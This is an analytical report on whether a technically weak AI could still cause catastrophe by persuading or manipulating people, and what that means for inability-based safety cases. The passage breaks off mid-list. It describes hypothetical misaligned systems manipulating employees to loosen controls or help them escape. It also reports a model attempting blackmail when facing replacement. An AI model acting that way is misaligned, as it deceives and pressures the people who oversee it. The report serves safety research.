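# Persuasion and manipulation of people as a route to serious harm for AI systems that lack technical skills

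## What an inability argument claims, and where people come into it

An AI system could do serious harm by two routes. On the technical route, it relies on its own skills, such as hacking, weapons design or AI research. On the social route, it gets people to act for it, and these human collaborators may or may not know that they are working for an AI system. Developers have often defended releasing a model by arguing that it could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Most of their evidence for this inability argument concerns the technical route, but a model that is very bad at hacking may still be good at persuading people. Researchers disagree about whether this defeats the argument, and some of the disagreement is about what exactly the argument claims.

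### Safety cases and four kinds of argument

The claim usually forms part of a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that deploying a given system in a given setting keeps risk acceptably low. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and the practice later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, made safety cases a research programme in 2024, and the developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks.

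Much of the vocabulary comes from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They define a safety case as an argument that the probability of a catastrophe during a fixed period of use stays below some threshold (their example is 0.1%). They define a catastrophe as devastation on the scale of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond.

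- **Inability.** The robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The AI system is too weak to cause a catastrophe wherever anyone puts it.
- **Control.** The robber could steal the diamond if he were free, but he is in jail. Monitoring, isolation or other restrictions stop the AI system.
- **Trustworthiness.** The robber is able and free, and would not steal because he is committed to obeying the law. The AI system reliably behaves as its developers intend.
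- **Deference.** The owner hires a security service and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. A credible AI advisor vouches for the other AI systems.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as their systems grow stronger. An inability argument can be very good evidence that a weak model is safe, but it stops working early in that progression, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capability.

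The inability claim is also very broad. It says that the system could not cause a catastrophe "in any realistic setting", which includes an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power and no restrictions at all. Nobody can test that directly, so the argument goes through substitutes:

1. A red team, a group whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the strategies by which the model or its users could bring about a catastrophe.
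2. For each strategy the team designs a proxy task, which is a harmless task that the model ought to manage if it could carry out the real thing.
3. Developers train the model further on the proxy tasks, ideally on human demonstrations, and check that it still fails. This step is elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. It guards against clumsy prompting and against sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose.
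4. Developers then argue that the extra training really would have revealed the ability, that the model will not pick it up while in use, and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as users or the model itself.

Every step after the first depends on the list. In Clymer and colleagues' illustrative table, a terrorist asks a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, a model earns money and copies itself across the internet, and a model breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal a more powerful model. The matching proxy tasks are scoring above 50% on questions about bioweapon development, opening an account on Mechanical Turk (Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs), and spotting weaknesses in a login system. None of the strategies is to persuade anybody. They do not claim that the table is complete, and elsewhere they imagine AI systems that run hospitals or power grids and threaten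 to shut them down unless the developers help the systems escape. Such threats put pressure on people, but the leverage comes from controlling the infrastructure, and a model that only talks would not have it.

Safety engineers object to this whole style of argument, and their objection bears on the missing strategy. Feakins and colleagues note that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in testing is only one part of the case. They say safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having looked for problems around release and found none. An inability argument relies on such findings more than other kinds of argument do, but finding no problems is evidence only where someone has looked.

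### Harm inability, absolute and limited

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, work out a version of the argument for misaligned systems, which pursue goals that their developers and users did not intend. Their concern is scheming, where such a system pursues its goal strategically and hides it. They split the risk into three factors:

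$$P(\text{harm from scheming}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

A "harm inability" argument concerns the last factor. The claim is that the model would fail to bring about an unacceptable outcome even if it were hostile and cunning and nobody took measures to stop it. For influence over people, the argument therefore depends only on efficacy (how far the model's attempts succeed) and not on propensity (how often it tries to influence anyone).

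In their worked example, the argument fails. An imagined AI agent prepares training data for other models inside the company that built it. Testers instruct it to slip the address of a digital wallet it controls into data about invoices, so that a model trained on the data would misdirect payments. The agent succeeds about half the time, so the developer has to give up on harm inability and turn to control.

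A claim of harm inability can be absolute, covering every setting, or limited to one deployment. In an example of a limited claim from Balesni and colleagues, a model with superhuman persuasive ability could not use that ability if its only job were to classify inputs, with no scratchpad (space to write out its reasoning) beforehand. Such a model might output only "spam" or "not spam", which gives it little means of influencing a reader. The limited claim is close to a control argument because it also depends on the model's surroundings. The difference is that the job itself restricts the output, rather than a safeguard added against a hostile system.

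The limited claim does not help in this way for a public chatbot, because the chatbot is deployed to talk freely with people. The developer therefore has to address what the chatbot could achieve through those conversations.

Balesni and colleagues also state that any inability argument assumes the developer has identified every dangerous capability that could lead to harm in the setting. They know of no agreed procedure for ensuring this. Among the threats they list, a public AI system could sway elections or attitudes towards safety rules, or influence a few politicians and executives. They name "targeted high-stakes persuasion" among the capabilities that matter. On their account, then, a developer who leaves out influence over people has not identified every relevant capability.

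### A model that can only talk

An invented case makes the gap easier to see. Suppose a company has built a conversational model called Parley. It cannot write a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), design a pathogen or do useful AI research. It is pleasant company, and millions of people talk to it, some of them every day. The company runs good tests, trains the model hard on the proxy tasks, and Parley fails them by a wide margin. If the tests are sound, the safety case has shown that

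- Parley cannot break into a laboratory's servers or steal a stronger model by technical means;
- it cannot invent a biological weapon, and can offer little technical uplift (extra ability) to a person who already wants one;
- it cannot build a more dangerous successor.

The safety case has not shown that

- Parley is unable to talk an engineer who already has access to those servers into copying the files;
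- it is unable to give a trained biologist a reason to use skills that the biologist already has;
- it is unable to influence someone whose decision would do great harm without any technical work, such as an official or a military officer;
- it is unable to organise a group of people who together have the skills it lacks;
- its effect on public opinion, added up over millions of users, is too small to matter.

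Uplift tests measure how much more a person who already has a harmful aim can do with a model's help. They miss the case of the biologist, whom the model could persuade to adopt a harmful aim and who may need no technical help.

The arithmetic is simple. Clymer and colleagues give the standard rule for combining two ways in which things could go wrong:

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = 1 - [1 - P(A \mid \text{not } B)]\,[1 - P(B)]$$

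Suppose that Parley's tests justify a probability of 0.01% for a catastrophe by the technical route, given that none happens by the social route. That is a tenth of the example threshold of 0.1%. If the probability of a catastrophe by the social route is 0.001%, the total is about 0.011% and the case holds. If it is 1%, the total is about 1.01%, or about ten times the threshold. These numbers are made up, and the technical tests don't help to choose between the two figures for the social route.

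Clymer and colleagues say an AI deployment causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of its AI systems. They expressly include misuse by people and AI systems that collaborate with bad actors. This definition makes it hard for the company to argue that its model did not cause the harm in these stories because a person carried it out. If a model talked a biologist into releasing a pathogen over months of conversation, it would surely count as a cause. A slight shift in what millions of people think about some policy is harder to classify, because the model's involvement is less clearly direct.

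Parley is technically much weaker than the leading models of 2026. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, describes the model as highly capable at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, and bases its case mainly on evidence that the model lacks dangerous goals. Some inability claims about particular dangers remain, though. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, judges that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel chemical or biological weapons.

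The scope of these documents resembles that of Parley's safety case in one respect. The *Risk Report* covers sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons threat, but has no separate category for persuasion. Sabotage includes a model manipulating an organisation's decisions, but the *Sabotage Risk Report* excludes threats in which intentional harmful acts by people play a central role. On a plain reading, the report covers a model that tricks an employee into a harmful step, but not one that persuades an employee to adopt a harmful aim and act on it deliberately.

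### Persuasion, manipulation and the forms they take

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) distinguishes three types of "talking people into things", each with two forms. The paper considers a misaligned system working inside the company that built it, and the examples below either come from that setting or adapt the paper's list of techniques to it.

| Type | Form | How it works | Example |
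|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Inducement | Makes the act pay | The system promises an ambitious employee a large reward for loosening security |
| Incentives | Coercion | Makes refusal costly | It threatens to reveal compromising information |
| Persuasion | Rational | Offers reasons that are valid, or look valid | It argues from evidence that it needs wider access for safety research |
| Persuasion | Non-rational | Exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases | It wears down a person's confidence until they rely on its judgement |
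| Deception | Explicit | States something false | It invents a crisis that calls for quick action |
| Deception | Implicit | Leaves out contrary evidence | It summarises test results and omits the bad ones |

Real attempts often mix the types. A model with no money or compromising information can still promise a reward it will never pay, or forge blackmail material.

Dassanayake and colleagues call all of this manipulation, including persuasion, because they define a manipulation attack as one that steers employees towards outcomes that benefit the misaligned system and harm the employee or the company. In this report, persuasion is the general term for changing what someone believes, wants or does through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them, exploiting their weaknesses or pressuring them. Blackmail and lies are manipulation under both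 definitions. A well-reasoned case for a terrible act is manipulation under Dassanayake and colleagues' definition, but only persuasion under ours.

The choice of words affects what a safety case has to cover. A developer who showed only that a model cannot manipulate people, in the narrower sense, would not have ruled out that it could convince an engineer to leak the files with a good argument. Dassanayake and colleagues want an inability claim to rest on evidence for every type in their scheme, because the types call for different skills and resources, and a model that lies poorly might still argue very well.

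### Three views of the gap

One view holds that influence over people defeats the inability claim, since a system that can influence the right person does not need that person's skills. Another holds that causing a catastrophe through people would take abilities that developers already test for, so a model as weak as Parley would fail at that too. A third holds that the inability argument has this gap in principle, but that AI influence outside experiments is still too weak for the gap to matter much.

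The three views differ on how persuasive language models are in controlled experiments, how much of that carries over to ordinary life, and whether a system can be socially skilled while technically weak. Some proponents picture a single decisive conversation and others a campaign across many, which would require different things of a model. The views also differ on how much weight to give to rare people among very many users, both those whom an AI system influences far more easily than the average user and those whose position lets them do great harm with one decision. Each view has to account for what AI systems have already obtained from people, and for what human persuaders have done without material means of their own. The views also differ on what a test would have to show before a developer could say that a model is unable to do harm through people.

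## The case that influence over people defeats the claim

The infant in Clymer and colleagues' example cannot steal the diamond because he cannot walk. But an infant who could talk the owner into handing over the diamond would not need to walk. On the first view, a developer who tests only technical skills has only checked whether the infant can walk. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Some people, alone or together, could cause a catastrophe with the skills, access or authority they already have.
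2. Communication alone could get at least some of these people to do it, whether or not they understood what they were doing.
3. An AI system could be good enough at communication to bring this about while being bad at technical work.
4. Therefore, showing that a system is bad at technical work does not show that it could not cause a catastrophe.

The first three premises are empirical. The first is hard to deny, since some people look after dangerous pathogens and others handle nuclear weapons. The second is easy to accept in a weak form, because everyone agrees that words can change minds a little. But the argument requires a stronger form, in which words can get someone to do something terrible, and controlled experiments mostly measure smaller effects, such as shifts in opinion. More direct evidence comes from what AI systems have already obtained from people and from the record of human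 persuaders, such as the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect whose members made nerve gas. The third premise depends on whether an AI system can have social skill without technical skill, and some of the people most worried about persuasive AI doubt that it can.

The conclusion is only about what the technical tests show, so premises 2 and 3 don't have to be probable. They have to be probable enough that a developer can't ignore them. Suppose someone gives the first premise a probability of 90%, the second 20% if the first is true, and the third 5% for a particular model if the other two are true:

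$$0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.009$$

That is 0.9%, or nine times the example threshold of 0.1%. The numbers are invented, and the figure would be lower if a model with the ability might still fail when it tried. But someone could be 99% confident that the model can't cause serious harm by influencing people and still be unable to sign a safety case that relies on inability alone. Good tests of the model's influence over people could make the case acceptable by lowering the 5% to about 0.5%.

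Influence over people is a known way of causing harm, and there is some evidence that AI systems are good at it. The argument depends on both points. Without them, the same reasoning would defeat any safety case, because anyone can imagine an untested ability and attach a small probability to it.

### From the AI box to superhuman persuasion

The idea long predates modern chatbots. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, was arguing with people who wanted to keep an advanced AI in sealed hardware, with one text channel to its programmers. They thought they could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky thought a mind faster and better than a human one would make them want to let it out, and he offered to play the AI himself. In two "AI-box" games, he chatted privately for at least two hours with a "gatekeeper", who would receive $10 in the first game and $20 in the second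 for keeping him in. By his account, both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

After the first two games, Yudkowsky wrote down a fuller set of rules. The person playing the AI can't offer real money, and a trick that gets the gatekeeper to type the wrong phrase doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. Neither player may ever reveal what they said. Yudkowsky wanted secrecy because he thought anyone who read the conversation would insist that it wouldn't have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also prevents anyone else from checking what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would persuade someone with a real responsibility. He himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

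Other players have had mixed results. Tuxedage reports two wins in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* In *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating*, another player describes failing to get out, although the gatekeeper gave the pretend AI access to the databases of 500 hospitals.

These games are weak evidence for the second premise, because letting a pretend AI out of a pretend box costs a few dollars and hurts nobody. But the persuader was an ordinary human, so if the games show anything, it is that this persuasion did not require a superhuman mind. They have no bearing on the third premise, because the AI Yudkowsky had in mind was better than people at thinking in general.

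The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists "social manipulation" as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of the relevant chapter. The others are hacking, strategizing, technology research, economic productivity and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom also thought that AI systems might have very uneven skills, and that they could use a few strong skills to gain others. An AI that was good at AI research, for instance, could build itself social skills. Presumably a persuasive system could also get researchers to improve it.

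This supports the third premise in principle, but Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilization. Parley, the invented chatbot that can only talk, would fall far short of that. The computer scientist Ernest Davis also criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The same doubt applies to persuasion, since a model might be far better at it than any human and still fail to get most people to do terrible things.

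In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what would happen in a future with no superhuman mind if people had powerful tools for persuading one another. In an earlier version of the essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, he labelled the idea as speculation and quoted the writer Wei Dai, who had imagined a system that takes any conclusion and any target audience and returns the most convincing arguments. Such a tool resembles Parley more closely than anything in Bostrom does, because it needs neither technical skill nor a goal of its own. But Kokotajlo expected progress to be slow and defences to improve, so that people would reason together somewhat worse than before. That would be bad and might make other disasters more likely, but it would be hard to call it a catastrophe that a particular model had caused.

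Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further on 25 October 2023. In a social media post reproduced on the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, he said he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. This is a claim about the order in which two superhuman abilities will arrive, though people often cite it as support for something like the third premise. A system could be a superhuman persuader, fall short of superhuman general intelligence, and still be an excellent hacker. Altman also gave no argument for his prediction in the post. The summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) reported that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover.

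Yudkowsky later returned to the subject with Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superhuman AI. On the book's website, *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* describes a suggestion the two heard from senior people in the field. The suggestion was that an AI with great rhetorical skill could persuade the world's politicians to ban dangerous AI development, and that this would be safe because the AI would only talk.

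Yudkowsky and Soares think this is wrong. If an AI had a reputation for changing anyone's mind about anything, sensible people would refuse to speak to it. To succeed anyway, it would have to predict how people would react to many possible messages and find the few that worked. They think this would take abilities general enough to use on other problems, just as a system trained to drive red cars can also drive blue ones. Such an AI would therefore be dangerous even if its only job was to talk.

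Their argument supports the view's conclusion that talking is not safe in itself, but it undermines the third premise. If superhuman persuasion requires general ability, then a model that fails every technical test is probably not a superhuman persuader, and the developer can say so in the safety case. But Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI that can win over wary world leaders. Parley's users are not wary, and some talk to it every day because they like it. If ordinary human skill is enough to persuade one of them to do something terrible, the argument about red and blue cars helps the developer much less.

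### Targeted high-stakes persuasion

Balesni and colleagues give the view a more precise ability to worry about. They define targeted high-stakes persuasion as being able to single out important individuals and persuade them to take extreme actions, with coercion counting as persuasion. The individuals fall into three groups:

- people in power, such as political leaders, top executives and military officials;
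- people with access to critical infrastructure;
- people with access to extremely lethal weapons, such as the service personnel who handle them.

Balesni and colleagues list targeted high-stakes persuasion separately from the abilities that developers already test for, which include general persuasion, hacking and weapons development. Concern about misuse often motivates those tests, and they say that this focus typically leaves out targeted high-stakes persuasion. The difference comes from who has the harmful aim, which is a person in a misuse case and the AI system in a scheming case. A scheming system may need help from a person with the right password or rank. The two cases can overlap, because a spy could also use a model to manipulate an official. But a test designed with propaganda in mind might measure how far a message shifts the average reader's views, which tells a developer little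 about whether a model could get a particular officer to do something extreme.

The persuaded person need not realize anything is wrong. In one of Balesni and colleagues' examples of an unacceptable outcome, an AI system convinces the leaders of the company that built it to loosen safety testing and controls. The leaders might believe they had made a sensible business decision.

Balesni and colleagues also leave developers a way to answer the argument without testing persuasion directly. To make an inability argument, a developer must either test every relevant ability or give good reason to think that a model that does badly on the existing tests would also do badly on the missing ones. A developer could therefore accept the first two premises and deny only the third, arguing that a model as technically weak as Parley would also be a weak persuader. The developer would need evidence for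 this, and Balesni and colleagues warn that inferring performance on one task from performance on another is often not straightforward.

### Whether a system would try, succeed and cause a catastrophe

Dassanayake and colleagues argue that a misaligned system working inside an AI company would be likely to try to manipulate employees. They also argue that it would be likely to succeed within the next few years unless the company had defences aimed at manipulation, and that success could be catastrophic. They add that because the stakes are so high, even modest probabilities of an attempt and of success deserve serious attention.

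To support the claim that an AI system would try to manipulate people, proponents point out that people are often the weakest part of a security system, so an AI with a hidden goal would have an obvious reason to target them. They also cite evidence that current models sometimes deceive strategically. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an engineer in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. The tests don't show that the blackmail would have worked, because there was no real engineer to give in or refuse.

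The 84% figure matters for estimates of overall risk, but it does little to defeat the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm. That argument depends on whether manipulation would succeed, not on how often a model tries it.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which models persuade about as well as people do, and evidence that larger models do better. They note that an AI system doesn't get tired, can talk to many employees and may know a lot about each of them. They also think that companies racing against competitors are easier to push into risky decisions. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they are indirect. Dassanayake and colleagues say that current models "probably lack" the ability to sustain a manipulation campaign in the real world, and that safety cases for present systems can still rely on inability. They were judging the models of 2025 and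 expected this to change as models improved. Even so, they claim only that a developer must argue separately that its system is unable to manipulate people, which is a weaker claim than that the argument fails.

The evidence about scale is a problem for the third premise. If persuasive ability grows with model size, a small, technically weak model is likely to be a worse persuader than a large one. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that abilities can appear suddenly, so the relationship may not be smooth. But their evidence mostly suggests that *future, stronger* models will be dangerous persuaders, while the case against Parley's safety depends on a weak model being one.

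Their account of the catastrophe also fits a technically strong model better. In their main scenario, manipulated employees help the system escape the company's control, and it then copies itself, gathers resources and may turn to bioweapons or cyberwarfare. Those last steps take technical skill. Parley would be no better at biology or hacking after it escaped, so it would still have to persuade people to do any further harm. Manipulation by a model that weak could lead to catastrophe if it helped a more capable system escape, or if the people it persuaded could do the damage themselves, like the weapons personnel Balesni and colleagues list.

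## The case that the social route needs capabilities already tested for

On the second view, persuasion adds no separate danger because the people a model wins over still need skill, access, money or organisation to do serious harm. If they lack any of these, the model has to supply it, and developers already test whether it can. For example, someone persuaded to release a pathogen would still have to make it, and most people can't.

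### A reconstruction of the argument

Nobody seems to have stated this view in full. The version here is reconstructed from ideas in several works, some by people who clearly don't hold it.

The basic doubt comes up in comments on *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how a persuasive AI might take power. One commenter imagines an AI that is extremely persuasive but could not run a civilisation without people, and asks what it would "actually do with newfound power". Another replies that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, get them to speed up deployment of robots that could run things, and then take over. In that scenario, people would supply whatever the AI lacked.

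*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists "tripwires", abilities that should trigger costly safeguards. It leaves out some candidates because another ability is a good proxy or early warning sign for them. Skill at AI research, for instance, stands in for skill at research in many other fields. Karnofsky keeps persuasion as a separate tripwire, though the same reasoning would let developers skip it if technical skill were an equally good proxy for dangerous persuasion. He defines the persuasion tripwire as a dramatic rise in the number of votes or other actions that a professional campaign can change per dollar, a measure that would hardly register a model that had won over a single biologist.

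*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses an analogy that fits this view well. A harmful outcome lies behind a gate at some height, and a person or group needs a ladder to reach it. The rungs are things like expertise, money, materials, access, staff and authority. Testers should ask which missing rungs a model can add. If it adds none, the harmful outcome is no easier for anyone to reach.

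Put together, the argument runs:

1. A persuaded person still has to carry out the harmful act.
2. The act takes skill, access, money or organisation.
3. Either the person already has these or the model has to supply them.
4. If the model has to supply them, tests of its technical skill and autonomy show whether it can.
5. If the person already has them, the person was already dangerous and the model has added nothing.

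The argument's main weakness is its last premise, because being able to do harm is different from wanting to. How much this weakens the argument depends on what the persuaded person lacks.

### When the person lacks the skill

Suppose Parley, the chatbot that can only talk, convinces a bookkeeper that the world needs a pandemic. The bookkeeper has never worked in a laboratory, and Parley knows too little biology to help. Uplift tests cover this case well, because how much Parley can help doesn't depend on where the bookkeeper's goal came from.

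The missing skill is also hard to supply. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But in a trial where 153 people did laboratory work, the leading models of mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed the stages. Models have improved a lot since then, but Parley is far weaker than the ones in the trial.

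The third premise doesn't quite hold here, because the bookkeeper could pursue the new aim without Parley's help, by using a more capable chatbot or spending some years studying biology. Tests of Parley don't cover either route, although the other chatbot's safeguards might block the first.

The tests can also understate what a model can do. In an essay for the research group Forethought, James Tillman (2026) describes models that keep improving when they get far more computing power for a task than they usually had in training. A model might have trained on at most 100,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning per task and still benefit from a million. Tillman thinks this makes it significantly harder to rule out dangerous abilities. He expects the effect to be easier to achieve in fields like mathematics and hacking, where progress is easy to recognise, so it would mostly weaken the technical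 tests that the reduction relies on. The effect matters less for a model nowhere near the danger level. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, and Parley would fail those as well.

### When the person lacks only the motive

For a trained biologist with no wish to hurt anyone, the only thing missing is a reason, and a persuasive model might provide one. A rough formula for the number of new threats a model creates is

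$$\text{new threats} = W u + A m$$

Here *W* is the number of people willing but unable to cause a catastrophe, and *u* is the chance that the model makes one of them able. *A* is the number able but unwilling, and *m* is the chance that the model makes one of them willing. Uplift tests measure *u*. The reduction argument in effect sets *m* to zero.

Suppose *u* is zero, 10,000 people are able, and the model has a one in 100,000 chance of making each of them willing. The expected number of new threats is then 0.1. If one threat in ten led to a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe would be about 1%, or ten times the example threshold of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but no uplift test result would change them.

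CSIS's ladder doesn't include motive. Adding it would be easy, since CSIS calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and a person's reluctance is surely such a constraint.

The closest existing tests measure whether a model will try to persuade people of something harmful. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* introduced one such test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro produced empathic and coercive arguments for joining ISIS. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, tested newer models and found almost no compliance on extreme topics from OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. These results concern willingness, so they can't support an argument that models are unable to persuade people.

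This case may still depend partly on other abilities. Dassanayake and colleagues would accept an inability argument for a model that lacks the prerequisites of manipulation, such as situational awareness and strategic planning. Developers can test for those without having the model persuade anyone. A model that can't plan is unlikely to pick out a biologist, hide its purpose and keep up a long campaign. But the biologist may already be one of Parley's users, and Parley could encourage a resentful person's worst ideas without a plan.

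### When the harm takes several people

A plot that needs a microbiologist, a courier and someone with money requires more of the model, which has to decide whom to approach and what to ask of each, pay for things, and recover when somebody drops out. Developers test for some of these abilities when they test autonomy, for example by checking whether a model can earn money or finish a long task. A model that fails all of these tests would probably be bad at organizing such a plot.

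An AI could also gain power over people by being very useful to them. The essay *levels of superpersuasion* suggests that an AI which ran a company or a government much better than any human could get people to do what it wanted without exceptional skill in pure persuasion. This supports the view that the social route needs capabilities already tested for, because a model that competent would hardly score poorly on the existing tests.

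People can do the organising themselves, though. Another commenter on *slightly super persuasion will do* imagines several talented people becoming attached to an AI that is likeable but not necessarily smart. The AI unites them but doesn't direct them. The commenter thinks that five dedicated, slightly above-average people with different skills would make a formidable team if they all trusted one another through the AI. In this scenario the people supply the planning, money and persistence, so the plot could go ahead even if the model failed every autonomy test.

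The same commenter thinks engineers and security experts would be the most useful recruits, but that young professional men of that kind seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to chatbots. If this one person's impression is right, the team is harder to assemble than it sounds.

### When the harm takes no special skill

Some harms depend on the rank or number of the people involved. A head of government can escalate a war by giving an order, because the armed forces have the skills and equipment to carry it out. Tests of hacking or biology don't measure whether a model could persuade the leader to give that order.

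Human oversight, the usual safeguard, doesn't help much against manipulation, because the AI can influence the person overseeing it. CSIS notes that the US Defense Department requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. That requirement guards against a machine acting alone, but not against one that has already shaped the human's judgment. CSIS wants independent tests of whether human judgment stays meaningful when AI influences intelligence, ranks threats and shortens the time to decide.

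A campaign of violence also takes little skill, since almost anyone can attack people with a knife or a car. But one such attacker rarely kills thousands, the scale Clymer and colleagues have in mind, so a model would have to persuade many people to attack. *levels of superpersuasion* points out that few humans have been that persuasive, and that those who were may have owed much of their success to a public already looking for such a leader. So a catastrophic campaign would need either organisation, which autonomy tests partly cover, or a society already close to violence, which tests of a model can't detect.

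### Three harms, step by step

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it work, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The theft that matters here is one in which Parley persuades an employee to steal a stronger model's weights. Stealing Parley's own weights would add little, because an inability argument has to hold even if the developer publishes them.

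| Harm | Step | Existing inability claim that covers it | What is left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | An unskilled person learns to make the pathogen | No real uplift in biology | Help from other models or from study |
| Biological attack | A skilled person decides to make it | None | The whole step |
| Biological attack | Several people divide the work | Weak autonomy, in part | Groups that organise themselves |
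| Theft of weights | An employee without access breaks in | Weak hacking skill | Employees who can hack without help |
| Theft of weights | An employee with access decides to copy the files | None | The whole step |
| Theft of weights | Someone sets the stolen model running | Weak autonomy, in part | Thieves or buyers who can do it themselves |
| Escalation of a conflict | The model reaches the leader | Weak autonomy, in part | Leaders or advisers who already use it |
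| Escalation of a conflict | The leader accepts a false picture of events | None | Nearly the whole step |
| Escalation of a conflict | The leader gives the order | None | The whole step |

Security measures address some of the remaining risk of theft. Karnofsky wants weights to be hard to steal even with help from insiders, and expects that to take a lot of preparation. Balesni and colleagues want security to match the threat from both human and AI insiders. But these measures are safeguards at the company that owns the stronger model, so they are not evidence about what Parley is unable to do.

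The leader's decision depends least on capabilities already tested for, because the state already has the weapons, the staff and the authority. Balesni and colleagues sketch a test that could help measure whether a model can give the leader a false picture of events. A model writes a summary that either accurately describes a research paper or misrepresents it, and a human evaluator has five minutes with the original to decide which. Developers could adapt this test to intelligence briefings. But none of the tests Balesni and colleagues sketch measures whether a model could get someone to take an extreme action, although they list that ability among the dangers.

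### Few, vetted and watched

A defender of the reduction can accept most of the table and still say the leftover steps are too unlikely to matter. Few people could cause a catastrophe alone. Employers and governments vet many of them, and their colleagues would often notice if they started behaving strangely. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues on evolutionary grounds that short conversations with untrusted parties shouldn't easily get people to change their actions in important ways. People also adapt. Karnofsky expects that early cases of AI fraud would lead banks to improve their defences before the damage grew too large, and laboratories could presumably do the same after the first few attempts to recruit their staff.

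This is a serious reply, and both *A* and *m* are probably smaller than a worried reader would guess. But vetting mostly checks what someone is like at the time, and the persuasion may come later. Much of it relies on signs of a human recruiter, such as unexplained money or suspicious contacts, and a chatbot that someone talks to at home may leave none. Vetting is also uneven. The people who handle nuclear weapons face strict checks, many university biologists face far fewer, and voters don't choose leaders for their resistance to flattery. Adaptation works well against fraud because each fraud is small, but the first successful biological attack could be catastrophic before anyone has had a chance to adapt.

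The evolutionary argument also has a limit, because a chatbot that someone has talked to every day for a year is no longer much of a stranger. *Risks from AI persuasion* says that a shortage of personal interaction time is the main limit on persuasion today, and that friends and partners probably influence people much more than existing persuasion techniques do.

The reply also changes what the developer has to prove, because it depends on the people who matter being well guarded rather than on the model being a poor persuader. A developer can reasonably count this protection, since the inability claim concerns realistic settings and real laboratories have security. But the safety case then needs evidence about laboratories, armed forces and rival companies that the developer doesn't run. With the invented numbers above, it would have to show that *m* is no higher than about one in a million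 just to reach the threshold.

Nearly everyone who talks to Parley lacks the skill, access or rank to cause a catastrophe, and the existing tests are good evidence that Parley can't make up the difference. The tests therefore cover the social route for almost all users, but they may cover much less of the risk, because the remaining users already have the means to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to show separately that Parley couldn't persuade a biologist, an employee with access or a head of government to act.

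## The case that AI influence is still weak outside experiments

Political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had capable language models for several years, and they have strong reasons to use them on people. Little seems to have come of this, so some sceptics conclude that AI influence is still weak, even though models do very well in experiments. If they are right, a developer could answer the worry about biologists and heads of government more simply, by saying that no current model, including Parley, is good enough at influencing people to get them to do something catastrophic.

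### Three sceptics

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, flatly denies that AI's persuasive success in studies carries over to the real world. He limits the claim to politics and social media, and to the kind of persuasion that studies measure, in which a model gives people information and opinions directly. He leaves out, for example, an AI that runs a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

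Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for Forethought, covers more ground and is less certain. He counts any directed attempt to shift someone's beliefs, preferences, emotions, attention or identity in order to get them to do what the persuader wants. That includes deception, building relationships and inventing new ideologies. He describes four rough tiers of ability:

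1. the median human;
2. the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat negotiating;
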